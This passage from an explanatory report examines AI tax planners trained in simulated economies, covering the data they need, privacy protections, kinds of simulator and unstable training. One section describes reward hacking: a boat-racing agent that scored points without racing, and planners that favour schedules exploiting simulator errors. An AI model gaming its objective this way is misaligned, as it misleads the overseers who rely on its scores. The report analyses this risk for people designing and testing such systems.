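American tariffs, which are taxes on imports, provide more recent evidence. In 2025 a newspaper-based measure of uncertainty about trade policy reached the highest level in its 40-year history, according to the Atlanta Fed's *How Long Will Tariff-Related Uncertainty Last?* (2025). In the Atlanta Fed's *Uncertainty over Trade Policy Will Cut Hiring and Investment, Say Business Execs* (2025), executives estimated that policy uncertainty was reducing their hiring by 13 per cent and investment by 16 per cent on average. These figures are far larger than the model's, but they are self-reported and come from a turbulent moment. The Tax Foundation's *Tax Trade Data Dashboard* warns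 that so many policies changed in 2025 that nobody can attribute the results to any one of them.

The uncertainty over tariffs came from politicians, and a planner wouldn't necessarily add to it. If a government published a frozen decision rule with a narrow cap on yearly changes, firms could run it on their own economic forecasts to estimate what they would owe. They couldn't do that with a planner that kept learning, and a cap as loose as 20 points would give them little protection.

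## The data the system would need

Even a frozen decision rule needs new data every year, because the taxes it chooses depend on what it observes. Designers also need past records to build the simulator, and evaluators need data to score the taxes after they take effect. These three uses require different records and pose different levels of risk to taxpayers' privacy.

### Building, observing and scoring

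Governments hold most of the relevant records already, but the records arrive at different speeds and each has gaps. Britain is a typical example.

| Record | Delay in Britain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | None: employers report on or before payday | Self-employment, profits, rent and interest |
| Income tax returns | Up to ten months after the tax year ends | Hidden income, and most employees, who don't have to file |
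| Company accounts | Up to nine months after a private company's financial year ends | Often, which people end up with the profits |
| Wealth | Surveys every two years, with results later still | Many of the richest people |
| Benefits | About a month for universal credit | People who qualify but don't claim |
| Spending | A year or more for household surveys, about five weeks after each quarter for most VAT returns | Which households bought what, in the case of VAT |

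To build a simulator, designers need detailed records of individuals over several years, because they can only estimate an elasticity by following the same people before and after a tax change. The records also need to link people to the companies they own. Otherwise, a shopkeeper who cuts her own salary and leaves the profit in her company looks like someone who has stopped working. The records can be a few years old, since people's responses to tax probably don't change much from one year to the next.

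Observing the economy requires more recent but less detailed data. A tax authority needs individual records to work out each person's bill, but it can send the planner only totals and apply the tax schedule it gets back to each taxpayer, so the planner never handles anyone's tax return.

The data needed to score the planner's results is the hardest to obtain. A simulator records exactly how much everyone works and consumes, but a tax return typically records neither hours nor spending. A government would therefore have to survey a sample of households or reward its planner for something simpler, such as income. Errors in the score matter most if the planner keeps learning, because each one changes the decision rule. If the rule is frozen, a wrong score can only mislead the people who decide whether to keep it.

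### What trained planners could see

The planner in the AI Economist can observe workers' trades but not their skill, as Zheng and colleagues explain. Real tax authorities can't observe skill either, but their task is harder than the planner's because workers in the simulation can't hide income.

TaxAI gives its planner seven numbers. One is the wage rate, and the others are the average wealth, income and productivity of the richest 10 per cent of households and of the poorest 50 per cent. Mi and colleagues assume that a government could collect data from every household, and they use averages only to keep the learning problem manageable. Using the same three figures for each of 10,000 households would require 30,000 inputs.

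*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that a government can observe every household. In its simulation, several governments compete for capital. Each sees the same averages for its own economy that TaxAI's planner sees, plus the tax and spending choices that governments made in the previous period. Real governments have more than averages but less than full information on every household, since they have an income record for nearly every employee but usually no yearly record of wealth. No tax form records productivity, so both simulations give their planners a number that a real planner would lack.

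The seven numbers also leave out the 40 per cent of households between the two groups. If incomes in that middle group fell by a fifth, the six averages would stay the same, and the planner could detect the drop only through the wage rate.

Averages hide differences within each group too. Suppose the poorest half of a small economy, ranked by wealth, consists of five households. They might each earn $20,000, or four might earn $5,000 and the fifth, a newly qualified doctor with no savings, $80,000. The average income is $20,000 in both cases, so TaxAI's planner would set the same taxes. The planner in *LLM Economist* receives histograms, which count the people in each range and would show four households in the lowest one. But a yearly histogram can't distinguish a family that had one bad year from one that has been poor for ten years. To tell them apart, the planner would need to follow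 individuals over time or receive further counts from someone who does.

More detailed data makes it easier to identify people. In a histogram of incomes in a small town, the top range may contain only one person, and anyone who knows who owns the local factory then knows roughly what that person earns. Combining income with age, occupation and family size produces many more groups that contain only one person. A neural network trained on individual tax returns can also retain traces of them, so a government that publishes its planner for scrutiny could reveal taxpayers' private information.

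### How close governments are to live data

Britain has had close to real-time payroll data since 2013, when most employers began reporting pay and tax to HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, on or before each payday. The reports cover about 30 million employees, and the Office for National Statistics uses them to make a first estimate of employment within about three weeks of the end of each month. Self-employed people, by contrast, may not report income earned on the first day of a tax year for almost 22 months. Since April 2026, those with more than £50,000 a year from self-employment and property have also had to send quarterly updates.

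Italy has gone furthest in recording sales between companies. Since 2019, nearly all businesses have had to send their invoices through the tax authority's platform, normally within 12 days of a sale. Invoices show sales and purchases but not profits, which also depend on wages, stock and the falling value of equipment.

Faster data would help a planner choose next year's taxes. A British planner working in early January could use December's wages, whereas the last complete set of tax returns would cover a year that ended 21 months earlier. But faster data wouldn't give the planner many more results to learn from, because people take time to adjust to a new tax and payroll figures would only track the same adjustment month by month.

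The planner would also get data on employees sooner than on everyone else. If a recession hit the self-employed first, payroll data would show no downturn for months.

### Missing people and wrong figures

Gaps in the records change the taxes a planner chooses. In the four-person toy economy, a planner that maximises equality times output picks a flat tax of 60 per cent. If the poorest person works for cash and appears in no record, the Gini coefficient calculated from the other three is 0.42 instead of 0.5, so the planner picks about 52.5 per cent. The unrecorded person also gets no share of the revenue.

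Missing income at the top has a larger effect. If the richest person leaves half of his income in a company and that half is missing from the planner's data, the measured Gini falls to 0.37 and the planner sets a tax rate of 45 per cent. He pays no personal tax on the half he keeps in the company and a lower rate on the rest.

| What the records contain | Gini without tax | Tax chosen |
|---|---|---|
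| Everyone's full income | 0.50 | 60% |
| No record of the poorest person | 0.42 | 52.5% |
| Half of the richest person's income | 0.37 | 45% |

Official figures also change after publication. In June 2025 the Office for National Statistics estimated that the number of employees on British payrolls had fallen by 109,000 in May. A month later, with more reports in, it put the fall at 25,000. A planner with a frozen rule might have responded to the first figure with an unnecessary tax cut, but it could correct the mistake once the new figure arrived. A planner that was still learning and had changed taxes that spring would have come to greatly overestimate the resulting job losses, and later revisions would not correct that unless the designers replaced the score based on the first figure.

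The designers could wait for final figures before letting the planner learn. The score for one year's taxes would then arrive when another year's taxes were already in force, so the designers would have to track which taxes produced which result. Waiting two years for each score would also remove most of the benefit of continued learning.

Some errors in the data are deliberate. Officials who want their planner to look successful could delay tax refunds from December to January, which raises this year's revenue and lowers next year's. They could also change the definition of income or debt. Greece reported a budget deficit of 5 per cent of GDP for 2008, then revised the figure to 7.7 per cent after a change of government in October 2009. A planner designed to keep deficits below a limit would have used the first figure as if it were correct. An independent statistics office should therefore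 calculate the planner's score, using definitions fixed before the planner starts.

Taxpayers can influence the figures too. A few very rich people can move the average wealth of the top 10 per cent, although one household can't noticeably move a national average. If their accountants knew how the planner responded to the top 10 per cent's average, they would have a reason to value private companies and paintings as low as the law allows.

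### When tax records serve another purpose

A planner would give governments a reason to collect more data about taxpayers and to link it, which would also make the data more useful for purposes other than taxation. In the United States, for example, there has been a dispute over sharing tax records with immigration authorities.

After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of tax records, Congress barred the IRS from sharing them with other agencies except under strict conditions. In April 2025 the Trump administration arranged for the IRS to give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds and deports people in the country illegally. The acting head of the IRS resigned over the agreement, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal*. In June ICE asked for the last known addresses of 1.28 million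 people. The IRS supplied 47,289 in August, fewer than 4 per cent, Thomson Reuters reported.

The law requires an agency making such a request to first provide the taxpayer's address, which helps confirm the person's identity. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the IRS's automated check accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even one that wasn't a real postcode. In February 2026 the IRS acknowledged in a court filing that it had mistakenly handed over data on thousands of immigrants (Bloomberg Government, *IRS Mistakenly Shares Data on Thousands of Immigrants With ICE*, 2026).

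The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA (2026), found that the IRS program for sharing addresses with ICE could not match ICE's records to tax records accurately or consistently. The program made false matches, and small differences in names and addresses also led the IRS to withhold addresses in cases that may have been genuine matches, according to the inspector general's finding quoted by FedScoop. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Data Sharing Deal With ICE Failed to Meet Set Safeguards* (2026) reports that ICE had not met data safety standards before it signed the agreement. Anyone linking payroll, benefits and company records for a planner would face the same matching problem on a much larger scale.

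On 8 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a preliminary order that blocks the IRS-ICE data sharing. The court found that the arrangement likely violates the law, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review", as Raymond reported. The administration relies on an exception for criminal investigations. In a separate case, judges on another appeals court suggested that the administration's reading of this exception could let it target almost anyone's tax return, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

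The block was still in force at the start of October 2026, but ICE had received the addresses before it began. TaxProf Blog (2026) also describes efforts by ICE and its parent department to buy taxpayer identification numbers from private companies, which critics see as a way around the courts.

The IRS has drafted a tax form for 2026 that asks all filers whether they are citizens or nationals, or have permission to work. The Treasury wants the answers so it can deny some tax credits to people without legal status. Sweet (2026) reports in *A new Trump proposal would require tax filers to disclose citizenship status* that the Treasury has not said whether immigration authorities would see them. People without permission to work would have to admit it, commit a felony by lying, or stop filing. Shaw (2026) reports in *Former IRS chiefs, taxpayer advocate want Form 1040 citizenship question dropped*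 that experts, including two former IRS commissioners, want the question removed.

Many of the people most likely to stop filing use a taxpayer identification number issued to those who can't get a Social Security number. Sweet cites 3.8 million returns filed with these numbers, which account for $14.4 billion in income tax and $6.5 billion in Social Security and Medicare taxes. Losing a tenth of that money would cost the government about $2.1 billion, slightly more than the maximum of $2 billion the administration says the new question could save. The loss would be smaller if employers kept deducting tax from wages.

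Later returns would then include fewer low-paid immigrants, and a planner trained on them could not distinguish people who had stopped filing from people who had left the country. The new question would also add citizenship to the data. Unless the planner's designers removed it, the planner could use it as a tag and set different taxes for citizens and non-citizens. Nina Olson of the Center for Taxpayer Rights told Sweet that the IRS doesn't need to know anyone's citizenship to process a return. Officials should likewise have to explain what each item of data would add to a planner's decisions before they collect it.

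### Protecting the records

Confidentiality law is the oldest protection for tax data. American law treats developing tax policy as part of tax administration, so Treasury staff can already use returns to design taxes. A government could let a planner use returns on the same basis and ban every other use of the data it collects for the planner. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Sharing Taxpayer Info With ICE Is a Data Governance Issue* argues that tax data should move between agencies only through narrow processes that auditors can check. But these laws protect the data only if officials follow them or a court stops violations in time.

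The law also doesn't stop people from stealing tax data. In 2019 hackers took the records of about five million people from the tax authority of Bulgaria, a country of seven million. An IRS contractor stole the tax returns of Donald Trump and thousands of other rich Americans and gave them to news organisations. A court sentenced him to five years in prison in 2024. A database that linked tax returns to wealth, benefits and spending would be a more valuable target than either set of records.

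Secure research access reduces the number of copies of taxpayers' records. Approved researchers analyse the records inside a protected system, with names removed, and staff check the results before releasing them. The people who build the simulator could work this way, because they need individual records only to estimate how taxpayers behave.

Synthetic tax data replace real taxpayers with invented ones who are statistically similar as a group. Outside experts could use the data to test a planner without seeing anyone's return. But the invented taxpayers reproduce only the patterns their makers thought to include. For example, real taxpayers often report incomes just below a threshold where the tax rate jumps. If the synthetic data leave out this cluster, a simulator built on them will underestimate tax gaming.

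Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is epsilon. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so nobody can learn much about whether a particular person is in the data. The usual method adds random noise to each figure, with an average size equal to the most that one person could change the figure, divided by ε.

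The loss of accuracy depends on the size of the group. Suppose a tax authority publishes average incomes and counts any income above $1 million as $1 million. One person can then change the group's total by at most $1 million, so with ε at 0.1 the noise added to the total averages $10 million in size.

| Taxpayers in the group | Average error in mean income |
|---|---|
| 500 | $20,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 |
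| 1 million | $10 |
| 100 million | 10 cents |

The noise barely changes a national average but makes the average for a village useless. At the top of the distribution, the cap does more damage than the noise, because someone who earns $50 million counts as earning $1 million. Raising the cap to $50 million would fix that but make every error in the table 50 times as large.

Histograms largely avoid this trade-off. One person changes a count by at most one, however rich they are, so with the same ε each count is wrong by about 10 people on average. That hardly matters in an income range with 100,000 taxpayers. A planner that observes histograms would get more information about the income distribution than TaxAI's planner does, with less noise at the top. Counts of small groups would still be a problem, because if 40 people in a town have a rare disability, an error of 10 is a quarter of the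 group. Privacy losses also add up over time, so ten yearly histograms with ε at 0.1 allow a combined factor of up to about 2.7.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from published figures, but it does not protect the original records. ICE got its addresses from the agency that held them. A government could put the planner's staff in a separate body that receives only noisy histograms, so that body would have no individual records to hand over. The tax authority would still need names, addresses and incomes to send out bills.

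## The simulated economy in which the system is trained

The planner trains in a simulator because it needs far more practice than a real economy could provide. In one TaxAI experiment, training took about 600,000 steps, each representing a year. A simulator also lets designers test ruinous taxes without hurting anyone, and compare two tax schedules by rerunning the same economy with the same random events. The drawback is that everything the planner learns about taxpayers comes from the simulator.

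Surveys and tax records describe taxpayers well but show much less about how they react to tax. The four main kinds of simulator account for those reactions in very different ways.

| Kind | What goes in | How people respond | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsimulation | Tax returns or surveys, and detailed tax law | Barely, through fixed formulas | Most changes in behaviour, wages and prices |
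| Household model (TaxAI) | Survey data on wealth, and assumed preferences | They learn how much to work and save | Borrowing, unemployment, moving abroad |
| Grid world (AI Economist) | Invented workers with different skills | They learn to gather, build and trade | Saving, firms, real data |
| Language-model personas (*LLM Economist*) | Census data on incomes and jobs | A language model picks their working hours | Saving, firms, tax avoidance |

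### Microsimulation

Microsimulation models represent tax law in the most detail but include the least behaviour. Some are open to anyone, such as EUROMOD, which covers the European Union's member states, and PolicyEngine, which covers the United States and Britain. The Urban-Brookings Tax Policy Center's model has thousands of settings. According to Brookings, it lowers reported income a little when rates rise, and it also accounts for changes in when people sell investments that have gained value and which deductions they claim. But this model and the US government's own make few such adjustments.

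A planner can't train on a model in which nobody reacts to taxes, because taxing everything and sharing it out equally would have no downside. A microsimulation model is more useful as a second stage, after another simulator has predicted what people will earn under a new tax. It can then calculate what each of them would owe under the full tax code.

### Households that work and save

TaxAI is a Bewley-Aiyagari model, a standard type in economics. Its households have unpredictable earnings that they can't insure, so they save for bad years. It has many households, one firm, one bank and a government, and each year runs as follows:

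- Each household chooses its working hours and the share of its money to save. It can see its own savings and productivity, the wage rate, and averages for the rich and the poor.
- It earns the wage rate times its productivity times its hours, plus 4 per cent interest on its savings.
- The government taxes income, wealth and spending.
- The bank lends the savings to the firm and the government.
- The firm's output is K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour. Doubling capital alone raises output by 26 per cent. Wages rise when capital grows and fall when people work more.

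Each household's productivity drifts from year to year. A household also has about a two-in-a-million chance each year of becoming a "super-star", with roughly 500 times the average productivity. In a 300-year run with 100 households, the chance that any household becomes a super-star is about 6 per cent. With 10,000 households, the expected number of new super-stars is six or seven. A planner trained on a small population may therefore have no data on the households that would pay the most tax.

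Mi and colleagues ran TaxAI with up to 10,000 households, compared with ten in the AI Economist. One processor thread simulates about 1,800 years a second with ten households but only four with 10,000, so simulating 600,000 years with 10,000 households would take about 41 hours. Only two of the seven learning methods produced results at that size.

The team calibrated TaxAI to the 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, the US Federal Reserve's survey of household wealth. The survey provides each household's starting savings and a ratio of wealth to income, 6.6, which the team used to set total labour and the longest possible working hours. These data don't measure how people respond to tax. In the simulation, that response depends largely on preferences that the team assigned, including one that makes hours rise by about 0.5 per cent when wages rise briefly by 1 per cent. The starting distribution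 of wealth will match the survey even if that number is wrong.

TaxAI also stops a run when inequality passes a threshold, a household goes bankrupt, or output can't cover consumption and public spending. A planner can learn to avoid these crises but gets no practice at recovering from one. Mi and colleagues call TaxAI "the most realistic economic simulator for optimal tax policy", but warn that their work "must not be rashly applied to the real world".

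Newer tools have mostly improved speed and links to established theory. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga, 2025) introduced an economy of learning households. It reproduces a textbook business-cycle model when it has one household and another standard model when it has many identical ones, so economists can check the learning against answers they already trust. *JaxMARL-BC* (Montagnani, Coletta and colleagues, 2026) made training in this economy 75 to 724 times faster and ran it with 200,000 households. *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) solved three standard models in one to three minutes each. The households in these models learn from past prices instead of tracking how wealth is spread across the population.

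Fast training lets designers test many assumptions. In two hours, Montagnani and colleagues completed 110 training runs that would previously have taken more than a month. They varied how much households differ in the return they earn on capital. The Gini coefficient of wealth was 0.20 when returns were identical and reached 0.72, within the range for most rich countries, when they differed widely.

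That match doesn't prove that differing returns cause inequality. Inequality could also come from enormous wages, like those that make TaxAI's superstars rich. A tax on wages would hit the superstars hard and largely miss skilled investors, so a planner could learn opposite lessons from two simulators with the same Gini. The economy that Montagnani and colleagues used also has no taxes yet, so someone would have to add them before a planner could train in it.

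### Grid worlds

In the AI Economist, simulated workers move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. The designers specify that workers want a mixture of money and leisure, and the workers learn how to get it. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with older simulations, whose designers wrote a behavioural rule for each situation. Effects that nobody programmed can emerge. For example, when a tax led the top builder to buy less, poorer workers sold less.

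Brookings reports that human volunteers who played the game often ended up with lower utility than the simulated workers, even with an interface designed to help them. The simulated workers' skill can help find loopholes before taxpayers do, but a planner trained on them may be adapted to more tax gaming than ordinary people would attempt.

EconoJax is a new version of the AI Economist's grid world, in which the resources are still wood and stone. According to Montagnani and colleagues, it trains 100 workers in 15 minutes, while the original needed several days.

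### Language models as taxpayers

*LLM Economist* replaces trained workers with a language model that plays 100 people. The paper draws each worker's earning power from a curve fitted to 2023 US census data and adds an age, a job and a short biography. One persona is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and feels that higher taxes punish success. Each worker sees their income before and after tax, their tax rate, their rebate and some history, then chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week.

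The designers still supply most of the simulated workers' behaviour. Each worker tries to maximise a utility formula, and the instructions include hints, such as that working less lowered utility, so the hours are too low. In one version, workers also lose utility when they are dissatisfied with a tax schedule. An entrepreneur earning about $180,000 said he was satisfied because he kept 68 cents of his next dollar, above his target of 65, but census data contain no such target. The paper's evidence of realism is that incomes match American ones when everyone works 40 hours, which tests the makeup of the workforce but not how workers react to tax.

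Other projects start from similar data. *EconAI* (2026) matches its personas' ages to census data and their incomes to 2018 tax filings, and *AgentEconomist* (2026) sets up its households using data from a long-running survey of American families.

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on reactions. It compares the predictions of 13 language models with the recorded choices of American households. The models received a household's background, its past behaviour and the state of the economy, then predicted what it did next. Some tasks covered real events, such as the tax rebates of 2001 and the stimulus payments of 2008. On tasks of this kind with numerical answers, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, had only 13.6 per cent less error than a forecast that nobody reacts.

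Across all the numerical tasks, boosted decision trees, a much older method that takes much less computing, cut error by 19 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the best language model. The language models' estimates were also too high on some tasks and too low on others, and averaging over many personas doesn't remove errors that all of them share. More encouragingly, the models did just as well on data published after their training ended, so their accuracy didn't come simply from memorising the surveys. Training a small model on ordinary household data also improved its predictions for policy changes it hadn't been trained on.

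None of the 32 tasks measures how much people's work or earnings change when their marginal tax rate changes, which is the most important reaction for a tax planner. The rebates and stimulus payments gave people money without changing how much they kept from an extra hour's work. In the closest task, people say how tax and benefit changes would affect them.

In a test closer to taxation, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S2-MAS*, used a model from their project of 500 million synthetic households to predict the spending of 1,060 real ones around China's 2018 income tax reform. It had 3.4 per cent less error than a model of perfectly rational households, but its average forecast was 19.7 per cent below actual spending. A government that relied on it would underestimate the revenue from a flat consumption tax by about a fifth. A smaller model from the same project predicted people's survey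 answers correctly 74.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for always guessing the most common answer.

Personas can also reflect the values of the wrong country. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) considers decision models, which choose between listed options without writing text and can therefore simulate larger populations cheaply. It cites a finding that one of the most popular, Jev, defaults to American values, which is a problem for any other country's finance ministry. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) corrects biases in language models' choices with a small amount of data from real people, but nobody has such data for a tax that no country has tried.

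### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. This became known as the Lucas critique.

The household in the opening example pays 30 per cent on its top $20,000 of income. Suppose it could set up a company for $2,500 a year and have that $20,000 taxed at 20 per cent instead. That would save only $2,000 in tax, so neither this household nor others like it would do so. Years of records would therefore show no connection between tax rates and companies of this kind. If the planner then raised the rate to 37 per cent, the company would save $3,400 and become worthwhile. A simulator built on the old records would not predict this change, however many households the records covered.

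Zheng and colleagues argue that learning agents avoid this problem because they adapt along with the tax. This is partly right, since workers in the AI Economist relearn how much to build and sell when a rate rises. But they can only choose among actions that the designers provided. No worker can set up a company, move abroad or hide income, so the simulation can't show what real people would do with those options. The designers also fixed what workers want by writing their utility formula. The risk of error has therefore moved from the rules of behaviour to the list of possible actions and the utility formula.

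*Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) tested tax rules trained in the AI Economist's simulated economy on types of worker that had not appeared in training. The rules, including those from the original AI Economist, did not carry over well. Fixed schedules, such as the US federal one, sometimes did better than rules that adjust to the economy. Planners trained against a wide range of worker behaviour did about as well as the best alternative for every type of worker. So simulating workers as learning agents doesn't protect a planner from wrong assumptions about people, but training on many different assumptions helps.

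*LLM Economist* also claims to reduce the problem by letting workers vote out the planner. An election changes who sets the taxes but gives workers no new ways to respond to them. Yang and colleagues more carefully claim that their method has some immunity to the Lucas critique, without claiming that it agrees with evidence on how people form expectations.

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026), a project led by TaxAI's first author, instead trains simulated households to imitate real ones in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey. These households behave more like people than TaxAI's do, but they learned their habits under the taxes of 2014 to 2018. Designers therefore have to choose between households like these and ones like TaxAI's, which adapt to new taxes but in unrealistic ways.

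### What a wrong elasticity costs

The toy economy shows how much damage a wrong elasticity can do. A planner that maximises equality times output sets a flat tax of 60 per cent when trained with an elasticity of 0.25, but the best rate is 33 per cent if the true elasticity is 0.5. Output in the table is scaled to equal 1 when there is no tax.

| True elasticity | Best rate | Score at 60% | Score at 33% |
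|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 0.636 | 0.602 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.506 | 0.544 |

If the true elasticity is 0.5, the 60 per cent tax leaves output about 23 per cent lower than it would be at the best rate, 33 per cent. The score is only about 7 per cent lower, because the higher tax also makes incomes more equal. But the score is 20 per cent below the 0.636 that the simulator predicted. The poorest person ends up with about $21,500, which is less than the predicted $27,000 but more than the $19,000 they would have at the best rate.

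The opposite mistake does slightly less harm. A planner that assumes 0.5 when the true value is 0.25 sets a tax rate of 33 per cent and loses about 5 per cent of the best possible score. Mistakes of this size are easy to make. Zheng and colleagues' estimate for their own simulation was less than a third of the value that worked best.

### How a planner finds the simulator's mistakes

A planner that searches many tax schedules tends to pick those whose benefits its simulator overestimates most, just as it tends to exploit errors in its goal. Suppose many schedules are equally good in reality, and the simulator's estimate of each is typically off by one point, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The best-looking of ten schedules will appear about 1.5 points better than it is, the best-looking of 1,000 about 3.2 points better, and the best-looking of a million about 4.9 points better.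 In practice, similar schedules share similar errors, which weakens the effect.

Gaps in the simulator are worse than random errors because most of them bias the planner towards high taxes. TaxAI's households, for example, can't move their savings abroad. Raising the wealth tax in the simulation makes them save less but never drives money out of the country, so heavy wealth taxes look less harmful than they would be. Most other missing reactions, such as emigration, avoidance and evasion, also make high taxes look better. However, TaxAI also leaves out the benefits of public services, which makes high taxes look worse.

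Reinforcement-learning systems have often found such exploits. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* describes a boat-racing game that also gave points for tricks, so the program learned to collect points without racing. It adds that the danger grows with the number of levers a system controls. A strange tax schedule is harder to judge than the boat's obvious misbehavior, because it might exploit a loophole in the simulator or be a real discovery.

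A high score from the training simulator is therefore weak evidence that a tax is good. Mi, Ming and colleagues had a language model choose income taxes to raise GDP, with and without trying them first in their simulated economy. Simulated GDP was 8.9 per cent higher by 2025 when the language model could try the taxes first. But the same simulator was used to choose and score the taxes, so this figure includes any gains from exploiting the simulator's errors. A fairer test would score the taxes in a simulator that wasn't used to choose them.

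### Testing a simulator

The most convincing test of a simulator is whether it can predict the effects of a past tax reform. A government could build one from data up to 2017 and have it predict how American households responded to the income tax cuts of 2018. The designers should publish the forecast before anyone compares it with the results, or they may adjust the simulator until it fits. The forecast should be more accurate than simpler ones, including one that assumes nobody reacts. It should also be right for each income group, since errors for the rich and the poor can cancel out in an average. Past reforms were mostly small, though, so predicting them correctly is only weak evidence that the simulator would be right about a tax far outside past experience.

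It is easier to hold out data, fitting the simulator to some years and testing it on later ones. Mi, Ming and colleagues did this thoroughly, and their simulated households' spending overlapped with the real distribution by 94.9 per cent in the test years, 2020 to 2024. But their method starts from each household's earlier spending and predicts only the change. The changes, which a tax planner depends on, were much harder to get right. By the paper's error measures, the simulator accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in changes in spending and 11 per cent of the variation in changes in working hours. It also produced too few people who don't work.

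The same team adjusted the wider economy's settings to match data from 2015 to 2019. This cut the simulator's error by 45 per cent in the runs used for fitting, by 33 per cent in new runs of the same years, and by only 17 per cent for 2020 to 2025. Reporting only the first figure would greatly overstate the improvement. The simulator also missed the 2020 slump, as would any model without information about the pandemic. When the team cut working hours by 8 per cent to imitate the pandemic, the simulator got the direction of the main changes right.

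Forecasts for untried policies are the hardest to check because there is no result to compare them with. Comparing several independent simulators can at least show where a conclusion depends on one set of assumptions. Mi, Ming and colleagues compared their simulator with an older model by the economist Mark Gertler. In both, the government borrowed heavily at first and reduced its debt later. Output rose by 0.1 per cent in the new simulator but fell by 0.5 per cent in Gertler's model, where the borrowing displaced investment in productive capital. A planner told to maximise short-run output would therefore borrow only in the new simulator. The team accepts that the comparison can't establish which model is correct.

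Officials can sometimes choose a good tax without knowing which simulator is right. In the toy economy, if the elasticity might be either 0.25 or 0.5, a tax of 46 per cent gives a result within 2 per cent of the best possible in both cases. It is not optimal in either case, but it avoids the loss of 5 or 7 per cent that comes from setting the tax for the wrong elasticity. A planner could search for such compromises by training in several simulators at once.

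This would work only if the simulators differed in their assumptions. *ADAGE* (2025) bases its tax-design experiment on TaxAI, and *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* adds a basic income to it. Planners trained in all three versions could all set a high wealth tax simply because none of the simulated households can send money abroad.

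## How the planner learns, and what trained planners have achieved

A tax planner learns by setting taxes for workers who are also learning, so the same tax can have different effects at different stages of training. Researchers call this two-level learning, with the workers on the lower level and the planner on the upper. The AI Economist is the best-documented example.

### One round of training

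A run of the AI Economist's trading world lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. All the workers share one neural network. It takes in each worker's own skill, belongings and surroundings, so it can have a good builder build and a poor one gather wood. The planner has a separate network. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, training repeats these steps:

1. At the start of a tax year, the planner picks a rate for each of seven income brackets.
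2. For 100 steps, the workers move around, gather wood and stone, trade and build houses. They can see the tax rates.
3. At the end of the year, the simulation taxes each worker's income and pays the revenue back in equal shares.
4. Each worker's reward is the change in their own utility. The planner's reward is the change in the social score, which is either weighted utility or equality times output.
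5. After two tax years, the training algorithm adjusts both networks so that actions that brought more reward than expected become more likely. The next tax year begins with slightly different workers and a slightly different planner.

Thirty copies of the economy run at once to supply more data. With four workers, each update draws on 24,000 worker actions but only 60 tax schedules, so the planner has much less data to learn from than the workers do. Full training takes 50 million steps without taxes, then another billion with them, which equals about 10 million simulated tax years.

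### Why training is unstable

Each side's problem changes as the other side learns. A house may be worth building under one tax schedule and not under the next, so the workers have to keep relearning. The planner may learn to favor a tax that scores well only because the workers haven't reacted to it yet.

The toy economy shows how badly this can mislead a planner. Suppose the planner maximises equality times output and has found the best flat tax, 60 per cent, which scores 0.636, and then tries 80 per cent.

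| Change in the tax | Score before people adjust | Score after they adjust |
|---|---|---|
| From 60% to 80% | 0.716 | 0.602 |
| From 80% back to 60% | 0.535 | 0.636 |

When the tax rises from 60 to 80 per cent, people at first work as much as before, so the score rises because incomes are more equal. Once people work less, the score drops below its starting level. Returning to 60 per cent would eventually raise the score, but it would fall further at first because incomes would become less equal before people worked more. A planner that updates too soon would wrongly learn from both changes that 80 per cent is the better tax.

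Workers can also stop working altogether. Early in training they act almost at random, which takes effort and rarely earns anything. If taxes are high as well, the workers may learn that doing nothing is best and never discover that building earns money. The planner would then learn from an economy in which nobody works.

### Staged training and enforced randomness

Zheng and colleagues deal with this by introducing the difficulties gradually. The first 50 million steps have no taxes, and the penalty for effort starts low and rises, so workers can learn to earn money before the penalty becomes large. When taxes begin, the highest rate the planner may set also rises gradually.

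The planner also has to behave randomly at first. Training adds a bonus to its objective for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here each p is the probability that the planner picks a particular rate. The entropy is about 3 if all 21 possible rates are equally likely, and zero if the planner always picks the same one. A large bonus early in training keeps the taxes close to random, so the workers learn to respond to all kinds of tax schedules before the planner starts to optimise. The bonus then shrinks, which lets the planner favour the rates that score well.

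The social score falls while random taxes phase in, then starts to rise at about 30 million steps, when the planner gains more freedom to choose taxes. When Zheng and colleagues reduced the randomness too quickly, the planner failed to improve, partly because poorly trained workers distorted its reward.

Other designs make the planner wait between tax changes. *LLM Economist* uses long tax years so that workers can settle before the next change. In the simulation by Guo and colleagues, where several governments compete for capital, each government keeps its taxes fixed for several steps while households keep adjusting. The researchers also start with almost no movement of capital between economies and increase it over the first 1,000 training runs.

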